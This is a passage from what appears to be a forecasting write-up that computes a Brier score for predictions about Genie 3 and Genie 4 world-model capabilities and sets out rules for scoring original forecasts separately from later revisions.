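| Genie 3 by the end of 2029 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.044 |
| Genie 4 by the end of 2027 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Genie 4 by the end of 2028 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.123 |
| Genie 4 by the end of 2029 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.348 |

The errors add up to 0.746, and dividing by six gives a Brier score of 0.124. If the six probabilities were exactly right, the expected score would be the average of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.19, so a score of 0.124 would be partly luck. It would also be weak evidence of skill, because the six outcomes depend on only two dates. A forecaster learns more by also applying the method to single abilities, such as 24 FPS at 720p or a 60-second memory, and scoring those forecasts.

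The score should use the probabilities published in December 2026. Later updates should be scored separately, so that a correct revision in late 2028 doesn't improve the original forecast's score. If nobody runs the tests on a plausible candidate, the forecaster should leave the question open rather than count it as a failure to match. Otherwise a lack of testers would worsen the score of anyone who expected a match.
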